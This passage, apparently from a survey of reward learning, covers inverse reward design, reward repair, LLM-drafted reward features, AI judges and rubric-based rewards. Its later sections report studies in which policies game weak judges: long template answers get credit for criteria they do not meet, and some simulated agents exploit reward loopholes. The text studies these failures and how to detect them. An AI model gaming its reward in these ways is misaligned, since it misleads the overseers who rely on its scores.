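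Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to handle, because we can't tell planning errors from preferences by behaviour alone. For example, a demonstrator who forgets to keep a robot arm away from a bystander behaves just like one who doesn't care how close it gets (a later section explains this problem).

Whether an inferred reward transfers to a new setting depends first on its form. A weight that subtracts 0.75 for each turn still makes predictions in another city, where knowing that the first route is worth 1.25 more than the second is useless. Even in the same city, if the first route closes, the separate route values predict that the driver will take the second route on 67 per cent of days, while the weight on turns predicts 82 per cent. The weight on turns is the better guide only if the driver dislikes turns themselves. If the driver was avoiding a steep hill that happened to lie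 on the routes with more turns, the weight will mislead the agent wherever hills and turns don't coincide.

The taxi experiment is some evidence of transfer, because a single set of weights predicted trips to many different destinations, but all of those trips were in the same city and by the same group of drivers. Feature matching alone gives less reason to expect transfer. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the agent will do about as well as the demonstrator in the environment of the demonstrations, but an average of 1.5 turns isn't a useful target in a city with a different street plan.

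### Demonstrators who are still learning

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's policy doesn't change over time. This assumption is a poor fit for someone who has just moved to a town, or for a viewer who tries several genres before deciding that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer when the demonstrator is still learning. The learner sees the reward of each action they take, but the observer sees only the actions. What the observer can infer depends on how the learner improves.

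One model assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it's whatever the learner did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the learner's. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to recover how much the other actions are worth. Someone who always orders the same dish may love it and dislike the rest, or may value all the dishes equally, which is the all-zero reward again, apart from a constant.

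The other model assumes that the learner picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β · estimated reward), and that the estimates approach the truth. The learner still takes worse actions sometimes, and the frequency of those actions shows how much worse they are. The observer estimates these differences by counting how often each action has occurred so far and taking logarithms, as in the example of the three routes. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor. The average error per step therefore shrinks towards zero.

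The early period can distort the estimates for a long time. Suppose the driver is new in town and tries each route ten times before settling into the 70, 20 and 10 per cent pattern. After 100 trips, the typical counts are 59, 24 and 17, which give gaps of 0.90 and 1.24 instead of 1.25 and 1.95. After 1,000 trips, the gaps are 1.22 and 1.86. An observer who knew when the driver had settled could discard the first 30 trips and get good estimates much sooner. Rarely chosen actions cause the most trouble, because the error bound grows as the probability of the rarest action falls.

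These results are theorems about idealised learners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential model doesn't capture people's limited ability to reason, because a person would need to know every reward exactly to follow it perfectly. The first model assumes much less about people, but it reveals only their favourite action. That may be enough for an agent that will face the same choice again, but not for one that has to choose when the favourite is unavailable, or in an environment where the same preferences call for different behaviour.

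## Correcting a reward that someone has already written

Designers usually have a written reward that works in the situations they tried, but inverse reinforcement learning does not use it. When the agent misbehaves in a new situation, the designer edits the reward and trains again, which fixes only the behaviour they saw. Learning a new reward from scratch would discard everything that was correct in the old one. The methods in this section keep the written reward, either as evidence of what the designer wanted or as something to repair.

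### What a written reward is evidence of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. If it takes the reward literally, it will drive through the lava when that is the shortest route.

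Inverse reward design assumes only that Alice probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. The chance that she writes a particular reward is

P(written reward | true reward) = exp(β · V) / Z

where V is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and Z is the sum of exp(β · V) over every reward she could have written. The number β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. This is the formula that Jeon and colleagues use for other kinds of feedback, with possible rewards as the options and the resulting behaviour as what each option stands for.

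Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across six cells of dirt and one across four cells of grass. Alice writes a reward of −1 for each cell of dirt and −2 for each cell of grass, so the routes total −6 and −8 and the robot takes the dirt. Before seeing her reward, we think it equally likely that she dislikes grass as much as she wrote or that she finds it no worse than dirt, which would make the grass route's true total −4. For simplicity, assume she could have written only one other reward, which would have sent the robot across the grass. At β = 1, she writes the reward that leads to the dirt route with probability 0.88 if she dislikes grass and 0.12 if she doesn't. The probability that she dislikes grass therefore rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

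A penalty of −100 for grass would have produced the same route, so it would have provided the same evidence. Neither route crosses lava, so the calculation also leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as before. This is true even if Alice deliberately wrote a penalty for lava, because a number that never affected the robot's behaviour in training has no effect on the result.

Finding Z takes a lot of computation because the robot must plan a new route for each reward that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate Z from a sample of rewards or use an approximation from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With the second method, the robot plans a path on the training map using the written reward, then treats that path as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. A larger β means more confidence in Alice as a designer.

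### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The robot now has many candidate rewards and has to choose a path. Suppose a cell of lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. A short path crosses four cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses nine cells of dirt.

| Value of lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −9 |
| 0 | −4 | −9 |
| +10 | +6 | −9 |
| Average | −4 | −9 |
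| Worst case | −14 | −9 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the short route, as if it were certain that lava was worth nothing. The uncertainty affects its path only if it plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the path whose worst-case reward is highest, which here is the detour.

They found that the robot avoided lava more reliably when it took the worst case at each step rather than once for the whole path. The robot works with a limited sample of candidate rewards, and a single candidate may not give a low reward to every kind of terrain. The worst case also depends on what is assigned a reward of zero. If the starting position is worth zero under every candidate, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Assigning zero to the average training path worked best, probably because the test maps usually contained a similar path.

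In simulated maps where lava covered 5 per cent of the ground, the cautious robot avoided it much better than one that took the written reward literally. The method also helped in a test of reward hacking with two terrain sensors. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the new maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot could not tell from training which sensor Alice's reward should rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

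Those robots had labels for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each cell, and Alice could not refer to lava in her reward. The robot still avoided lava when her reward was a weighted sum of the measurements. It did worse when her reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, as the +10 row of the table shows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also can't find the true reward if no candidate resembles it, and it treats a designer's errors as random when they may be systematic.

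### Asking about more rewards

We can infer from a finished reward which behaviour was best in training, but little about how the other options compare. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice wants a cheap flight, but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. After she penalises stops, the program correctly picks a nonstop flight for 7 dollars, so she doesn't notice that her reward ignores overnight flights.

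The program could instead ask her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. The first would lead to an overnight flight for 6 dollars and the second to a daytime flight for 8 dollars. She wants neither, but by choosing the second she shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

The program uses active querying to select its questions. It either offers the designer a small set of rewards to choose from, or fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to adjust the rest. Small sets let the program learn about second-best options. If there are five possible rewards, choosing the best of all five identifies only the favorite, while comparing them in pairs can reveal the full ranking, which is one of 120 possible orderings.

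Mindermann and colleagues simulated designers who answered 20 questions, and tested the inferred rewards in 100 new environments. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the sets actively reduced regret further. The designer could use simple weighted sums even when the true reward was more complicated, because the program learned from the behaviour each reward produced. But if the program was built on the false assumption that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it assigned high probability to a wrong answer.

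The simulated designers followed the program's formula with the β that it assumed, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer. These questions also wouldn't solve the lava problem, because the training map has no lava and so none of the rewards offered can make the robot cross it there.

### Combining rewards written for separate settings

When a designer tunes one reward for several environments, a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment. It treats each of these rewards as independent evidence about the same true reward and multiplies the probabilities, as Jeon and colleagues do with different kinds of feedback.

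Averaging the written weights is simpler than multiplying the probabilities, but it can produce a badly wrong reward. Suppose one kitchen contains a vase and no person, and another contains a person and no vase. In the reward for the first kitchen, the weight on keeping away from people is arbitrary, because it never affected the robot's path. An average would count this weight as much as the one the designer carefully tuned in the second kitchen. When the probabilities are multiplied, the arbitrary weight has no effect, for the same reason that the weight on lava has none in inverse reward design.

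Ratner and colleagues asked people to tune rewards both ways, writing a separate reward for each environment and tuning a single reward for all of them. The tasks involved grid maps and a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average, and the combined reward had 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. In follow-up studies that varied the number and difficulty of the environments, the reductions were smaller, at 25.7 per cent for time and 43.6 per cent for regret. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, but did about as well as tuning a single reward when every environment contained all of them.

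In the grid study, the 30 participants tried to reproduce a path the researchers showed them, which is easier than working out what they wanted. The robot also planned with the average of the candidate rewards, so it had no protection against a feature missing from every environment.

### Adding a learned correction

Inverse reward design needs a list of features and has to solve many planning problems, which limits it to fairly simple tasks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead leave the written reward in place and add a correction g, which a neural network learns from comparisons:

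repaired reward = written reward + g

They call the method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward. In the first round g is zero, so this is the written reward.
2. Ask people to compare trajectories from this policy with trajectories from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations.
3. Fit g to all the comparisons so far.

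The reference policy is used only for comparison here, and no penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. If the written reward has a loophole, the trained policy will probably exploit it and the reference policy probably won't, so the comparisons are likely to reveal the loophole.

Suppose a boat like the one in the lagoon gets a written reward of 50 for looping and 30 for finishing the race. The trained policy loops, the reference policy finishes, and a person prefers finishing. The Bradley-Terry model can fit this choice by lowering the reward for looping to 28 or by raising the reward for finishing to 52. Finishing then leads by 2 in both cases, which gives the person's choice a probability of 0.88, so the ordinary preference loss is the same for both repairs.

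They have different effects on behaviour that nobody has compared yet. Suppose the boat could also finish by a faster route, which the written reward scores at 40:

| Behaviour | Written reward | Loop lowered by 22 | Finish raised by 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 50 | 28 | 50 |
| Finishing as the reference policy does | 30 | 30 | 52 |
| Finishing by the faster route | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Once the reward for the loop falls, the faster route has the highest score, so the next policy tries it. Raising the reward for finishing leads the next policy to copy the reference policy, with no incentive in the reward to try anything else.

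Two penalties steer the method towards lowering the loop. Writing g(τ) for the sum of the corrections along trajectory τ, the full loss has three parts:

loss = preference loss
 + λ₁ · average of [ g(winner)² + g(loser)² ] over pairs that the written reward ranked correctly
 + λ₂ · average of g(winner)² over pairs that it ranked wrongly

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the repaired reward. The λ₁ penalty discourages changes to the rewards of trajectories that the written reward already ranked correctly. For a pair it ranked wrongly, the λ₂ penalty discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward but allows the other's to be lowered without penalty. The written reward ranked the pair in the boat example wrongly, so lowering the loop's reward adds no penalty, while raising the finish's reward by 22 adds a penalty of 22²λ₂ = 484λ₂.

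These penalties are useful if the written reward's mistakes are mostly too generous. Suppose it had scored the faster route at 20 instead of 40. After the loop's score falls to 28, the agent finishes the way the reference policy does and never discovers the better route. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a similar case, in which the agent ends up with behaviour that beats the reference policy but isn't the best available. To limit such problems, they set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the penalties shrink as that number grows.

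### How many comparisons a repair takes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In the insulin task, the true objective is the patient's health and the written reward counts the cost of treatment, which is the reverse of the example in the first section.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
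| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out their political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin | Counts cost instead of health risk | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Merging traffic | Pays for average speed | Blocks the ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

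After two rounds, the repaired reward led to much better policies than a reward learned from scratch on every task except traffic, where they performed about equally well. The two rounds used 722 comparisons on the tomato task and 12,482 on the pandemic task. Learning from scratch could also use trajectories from the reference policy, but it was still unstable after about 1,800 comparisons on the tomato task. In its training comparisons, the trajectory that visited more tomatoes was always preferred. The learned reward therefore gave credit for every visit to a tomato, even one the agent had already watered, and the agent stayed beside a single plant.

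With nine runs per method, repair was significantly better than every alternative at some stage on every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than repair once the comparisons had begun. Both parts of the method contributed. Without the penalties, the repaired reward for the tomato task overvalued the three tomatoes that the reference policy watered, and the agent ignored most of the others. This is the same problem as raising the reward for the finish in the boat example. Chenyang Cao and colleagues' residual reward modelling (2025) also learns a correction, but takes its comparisons from the trained policy alone. On the tomato task, it learned to value only the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler.

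It is harder to estimate how much of people's time the comparisons would take. All of them were computed from the true reward, whereas people would have to judge very long trajectories, such as 192 steps of pandemic policy. But the 6,241 pandemic comparisons come from pairing each of 79 trajectories with each of 79 others, and a person could probably rank those 158 trajectories with far fewer judgements. People's mistakes would also matter. On the tomato task, performance fell when the simulated person's accuracy on each pair dropped from 90 to 75 per cent.

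The method depends more on the written reward than on the reference policy. A reference policy with random weights worked about as well, but when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the written reward with a random one on the tomato task, the repair failed. They recommend learning a reward from scratch in that situation. A reward that wrongly penalised three of the nine tomatoes could still be repaired, but this took more comparisons. On the insulin task, training a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the results worse.

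They also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people judge by regret and make no mistakes, that they compare every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies, and that the repaired reward fits all their answers. Even then, the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

### Reward features drafted by language models

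Every round of repair requires running a policy in the environment, which can be slow or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) introduces EARS, a method that produces a reward before any agent has acted.

The method begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. They receive a short description of the task and a list of what the agent can observe. They agree on a few features that matter. For each feature, they write a short program to measure it and estimate the possible range of its total over a trajectory. For a pandemic, the features might include the share of the population in critical condition and the severity of the restrictions.

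EARS then makes up trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature. One might combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown, and another more cases with looser rules. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which makes it easier to choose between them. EARS presents pairs that the still-plausible rewards rank differently, and uses the answers to fit a weight for each feature. The reward is the weighted sum of the features.

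A designer who wants to avoid running the environment could also ask a language model to write the whole reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared this approach with EARS on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, using two true rewards for each. They measured how closely each approach's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Both approaches received the same description of the objective, similar to what a careful person might write, and a language model used it to make the comparisons for EARS.

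For the insulin reward based on health risk, direct writing scored 0.27 and EARS scored 0.85, perhaps because choosing between two concrete outcomes is easier than picking the number that balances them. For the traffic reward based on average speed, which is simple to write down, direct writing scored 0.94 and EARS scored 0.95. On the other traffic reward, which also involved safe distances and collisions, direct writing scored 0.27 and EARS scored close to zero.

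In another test, EARS used 2,000 comparisons from the true reward and scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and insulin tasks. These scores are probably too high. The true reward can't score an imagined trajectory directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the true ranking of the same real trajectories they later used for testing. But the features drafted by the language models clearly helped. When EARS used the raw observations instead, its score for the health-risk reward fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

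None of these tests used human comparisons, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible. They also didn't train policies on the learned rewards. Metz and colleagues found that a reward can correlate well with the true one and still produce a poor agent, so a designer would need to train a policy on an EARS reward, at least in a simulator, before relying on it.

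## Using AI judges and written criteria as the reward

In the tests of EARS, a language model rather than a person compared trajectories, using a written description of the objective. Chatbot developers were already using language models as judges in 2022, when Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional AI. They wrote a short list of principles, showed a language model two answers and one of the principles, and asked which answer followed it better. They then trained an ordinary reward model on these choices, although people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trace today's rewards based on written criteria back to this work. Constitutional AI used the same principles for every task, whereas designers now often use separate criteria for each prompt.

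With an AI judge, a designer can change the standard by rewriting a sentence and rerunning the labelling, which is much cheaper than retraining annotators. But a single judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so collecting more labels from it doesn't cancel out those errors.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can judge robots in a similar way. Given an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and frames from a video of the attempt, it classifies the attempt as a success or failure. The model can only judge what the camera shows, so if the cup merely looks as if it is on the shelf from the camera's angle, the robot still gets the reward, and training reinforces whatever movement produced that view.

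### Judges that write before they score

The reward models in earlier sections output a number directly. A generative reward model first writes an assessment, then gives a score or picks the better answer. Writing the assessment lets the model work through a calculation or check a claim, but this can take hundreds of tokens, while a scalar model needs only one pass through the text.

Two systems from 2026 are designed to save tokens by reasoning only about difficult pairs. Both first choose answer A or B with a single token, then use the token probabilities to decide whether to reason. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reasons if A and B have similar probabilities and too much probability has gone to irrelevant tokens. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reasons unless one verdict is at least about 150 times as likely as the other. To discourage the model from repeating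 its first verdict, Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained it on every pair twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B.

The table shows average accuracy on the same three benchmarks, which consist of answer pairs with a known better answer.

| System | Parameters | One-token verdict | Always reasons | Reasons when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 8 billion | 77.6% | 84.2% | 84.3% |
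| Zhu and colleagues | 14 billion | 76.8% | 82.9% | 81.1% |

The same model judges clearly better with reasoning than without it, but the advantage of reasoning over a good scalar model is much smaller. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 83.2 per cent. It slightly beats their selective system on two of the three benchmarks but clearly loses on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content when style also varies. Zhu and colleagues claim a lead of 3.2 points over the best earlier model, but they leave out this scalar model, which scores higher than every version of theirs. Reasoning may do more to reduce the amount of training data needed than to improve accuracy, since Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs and the scalar model needed millions.

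Selective reasoning also brings only modest savings. Wu and colleagues' system used 22.5 per cent fewer tokens on average than one that reasons every time. It saved 39 per cent on the easiest benchmark but only 6 per cent on the hardest, where the model was often unsure. Judging in pairs adds computation when training has to rank many answers to the same prompt.

Another option is to let the model reason but take the score from a scalar layer. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai et al., 2026) trains one model to write an assessment and a second to read it and output a number for each answer. The first model's reward is the probability that the second assigns to people's ranking of the answers, so training favours assessments that help the second model predict that ranking.

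They measured Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With 4-billion-parameter models, the scalar model scored 0.67, the generative model 0.59 and the combination 0.71. Ignoring ties, these scores correspond to about 84, 79 and 86 per cent of pairs in the right order. The generative model did worst even though it could reason, which suggests that a score written as text is a poor way to express small differences. The scalar model ranked the safety examples more accurately than the combination did.

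### Correct verdicts with flawed reasons

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so training that rewards only the verdict also rewards lucky guesses and the bad reasons that come with them. The judge's written assessment may therefore mislead the designer about why an answer won. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, estimate that 20 to 30 per cent of generative reward models' correct verdicts come with flawed critiques, and the figure for one small model was 44 per cent. In one of their examples, a person preferred one answer about the French Revolution because the other contained historical errors. The model chose the same answer but wrote that both were factually correct and that the winner was better structured.

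These estimates come from a language model that compared each critique with the written reasons of HelpSteer3's annotators, so a sound critique that raises a different point could count as flawed. In a check on 49 hand-labelled critiques, the comparison was right about 90 per cent of the time. Asking the same model directly whether a critique was sound gave the right answer 73 per cent of the time, and a cheaper model was right only 27 per cent of the time.

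Wang and colleagues gave the AI judge a bonus when its verdict was right and its main points matched those in a person's written reasons. This produced more accurate verdicts than rewarding the verdict alone. Few datasets contain written reasons, so they also trained another model to predict the bonus when the reasons are missing.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A designer can make the judge's task narrower by asking about one requirement at a time. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight that is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge decides whether each criterion holds, and the reward is

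R = (weights of good criteria met + sizes of the weights of bad criteria avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and the answer describes the warning signs and names a medicine but omits the dose.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says which symptoms need urgent care | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Names a suitable medicine and explains the dose | 3 | No | 0 |
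| Recommends antibiotics without an examination | −2 | No | 2 |

The reward is (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits the second criterion because the response names the medicine, the reward rises to 1.0. The policy then gets no extra reward for explaining the dose.

The sum can also rank answers badly even when every verdict is correct. An answer that meets both good criteria but recommends antibiotics scores 0.8, more than the safe but incomplete answer. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, describes several ways to avoid this. Some designers give a reward only when an answer meets every criterion, or check the reasoning only after the result has proved correct. Others give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. The survey cites an experiment in which this worked better than adding up separate verdicts, but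 the designer can't see which criterion produced the score.

Experts write the most trusted rubrics, but hiring them is expensive, so language models write most large rubric collections. A model can draft criteria from the prompt alone, or it can compare several answers and describe what separates the good ones from the bad. Most rubrics stay fixed throughout training.

### When the judge credits what isn't there

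Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains on rubric rewards for a long time. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model, about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and training shifted it towards the answers that scored above the group's average.

The study compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. It checked both against a panel of three stronger models that took no part in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 per cent in both fields.

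Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but not at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stays between 15% and 21% | Stays between 19% and 28% |

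By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel judged that the policy's answers lacked most of what they had newly gained credit for. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem: their rate in medicine also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise for a harmless reason, because the judge's random mistakes become a larger share of whatever is new once a policy has made most of its real improvements. This can't be the whole explanation here, because under the weak judge, the panel's overall score in medicine peaked about halfway through training and then slipped while the training reward kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written rubrics, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

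Mahmoud and colleagues also had a language model sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

- In 36 per cent of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as with the medicine and its dose.
- In 35 per cent the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated.
- In 29 per cent the answer covered the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim.

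The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A designer could therefore prevent some of them, whichever judge they use, by splitting compound criteria and asking for specific statements. A general warning is not enough, because the grading instructions already required the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing.

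The panel isn't perfect either. Its members agreed with the pass-or-fail labels of medical and science experts about as well as the strong training judge did. Their verdicts are more useful for showing that the weak judge's errors grew than for measuring the exact share of false credit.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric has no criterion for what went wrong. To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to answers from the model before training. The three panel models judged the pairs twice, once with the rubric and once without.

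With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The same judges reversed their preference, so the weak judge's mistakes can't be the cause. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what the trained model had gained and lost:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
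| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 per cent depended on the answer being free of errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could be misleading or long-winded. After training, the model met many more of the criteria for including content but slightly fewer of those for avoiding something. Its answers almost tripled in length and contained more false claims.

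This is a plausible explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by training on a more balanced rubric. The judgements without a rubric weren't neutral either, because the judges were instructed to rate conciseness separately and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. No people compared the answers, and a patient or doctor might value the extra coverage more than these judges did. On HealthBench's prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 instead of 1.02, which suggests the size of the loss depends heavily on the questions.

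A designer can use the same two comparisons to decide what to repair. If a stronger judge marks the same answers against the same rubric and rejects much of the credit the training judge gave, the problem is the training judge, and a better one should help. If the stronger judge gives similar credit but ranks other answers higher when it doesn't see the rubric, the rubric needs changing. In the experiments, the strong judge roughly halved the overall loss of quality in medicine and cut it by more in science, but didn't eliminate it in either.

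The survey describes designers who add penalties for failures they have noticed, or have a language model update the rubric during training as the policy changes. Adding penalties by hand takes continual work. Automatic updates can respond to new failures, but they cost more and can make training less stable.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Under the weak judge, the best policy appeared well before the end of training, but the training reward gave no sign of it. Regular checks by a strong panel would reveal the peak, at the cost of three extra judgements for every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy:

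1. Put the rubric in the prompt and have the policy write ten answers to each of 300 test questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Calculate it again for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result is normally negative. If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the difference is log 0.4 − log 0.5 = −0.22. A value closer to zero means that, without the rubric, the policy has become more likely to write the kind of answer it writes with the rubric.

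Those answers are a good target because following visible criteria is easy. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric. The policy trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without it. (Showing the rubric to the model isn't a solution, since real users don't supply one.)

In all four main runs, the signal correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). It peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score always peaked at or near the end. Stopping at the signal's peak would therefore have avoided most of the decline under the weak judge.

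The signal would not have helped with the incomplete rubric, because it measures how close the policy is to answers that follow the criteria and can't detect a quality they leave out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end, although the judges without a rubric preferred the original model at that point. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so it isn't clear how much the timing of the peaks would vary between runs.

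### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make shortcuts less rewarding by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step. They score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could win just by being scored on easier criteria.

Leaving out criteria at random makes the training signal much noisier for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for a broad improvement. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points because it meets a single criterion of weight 6, and another leads by 6 because it meets six criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, both leads average 3 points, but the first is always either 6 or 0, while the second is usually between 2 and 4. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation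 of their results.

The experiments used medical and science rubrics to train models with up to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's science answers eventually became templates that repeated headings and lists up to the length limit. At step 600, the training judge marked 89.5 per cent of the science criteria as met, while the stronger judge marked only 46 per cent.

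| 8-billion-parameter model | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger judge | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average over steps 400 to 600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

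The improvement in medicine may be noise. Almost every result comes from a single training run, but Yang and colleagues ran one medical setting twice, with a 4-billion-parameter model and 50 per cent dropout. Late in training, the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 per cent, and the model without dropout scored 23.2. The two identical runs differed by 3.1 points, which is more than the gain at 8 billion parameters. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be noise.

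Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout did. The science model without dropout scored 67.5 per cent at its best, ten percentage points above the late average with dropout. The stronger judge's scores identified that peak, but this judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the log-probability signal might be a useful addition. Neither group tested the two together.

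Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because the policy can still earn credit from the copy that remains. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a unit. This raised late scores for the 8-billion-parameter model by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Like ordinary dropout, group dropout only removes existing criteria, so it can't add a missing penalty for false claims.

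### Testing with a known bias

It is hard to tell whether a remedy works when the judge has many biases and nobody knows the true quality of an answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds one known bias to the reward:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature

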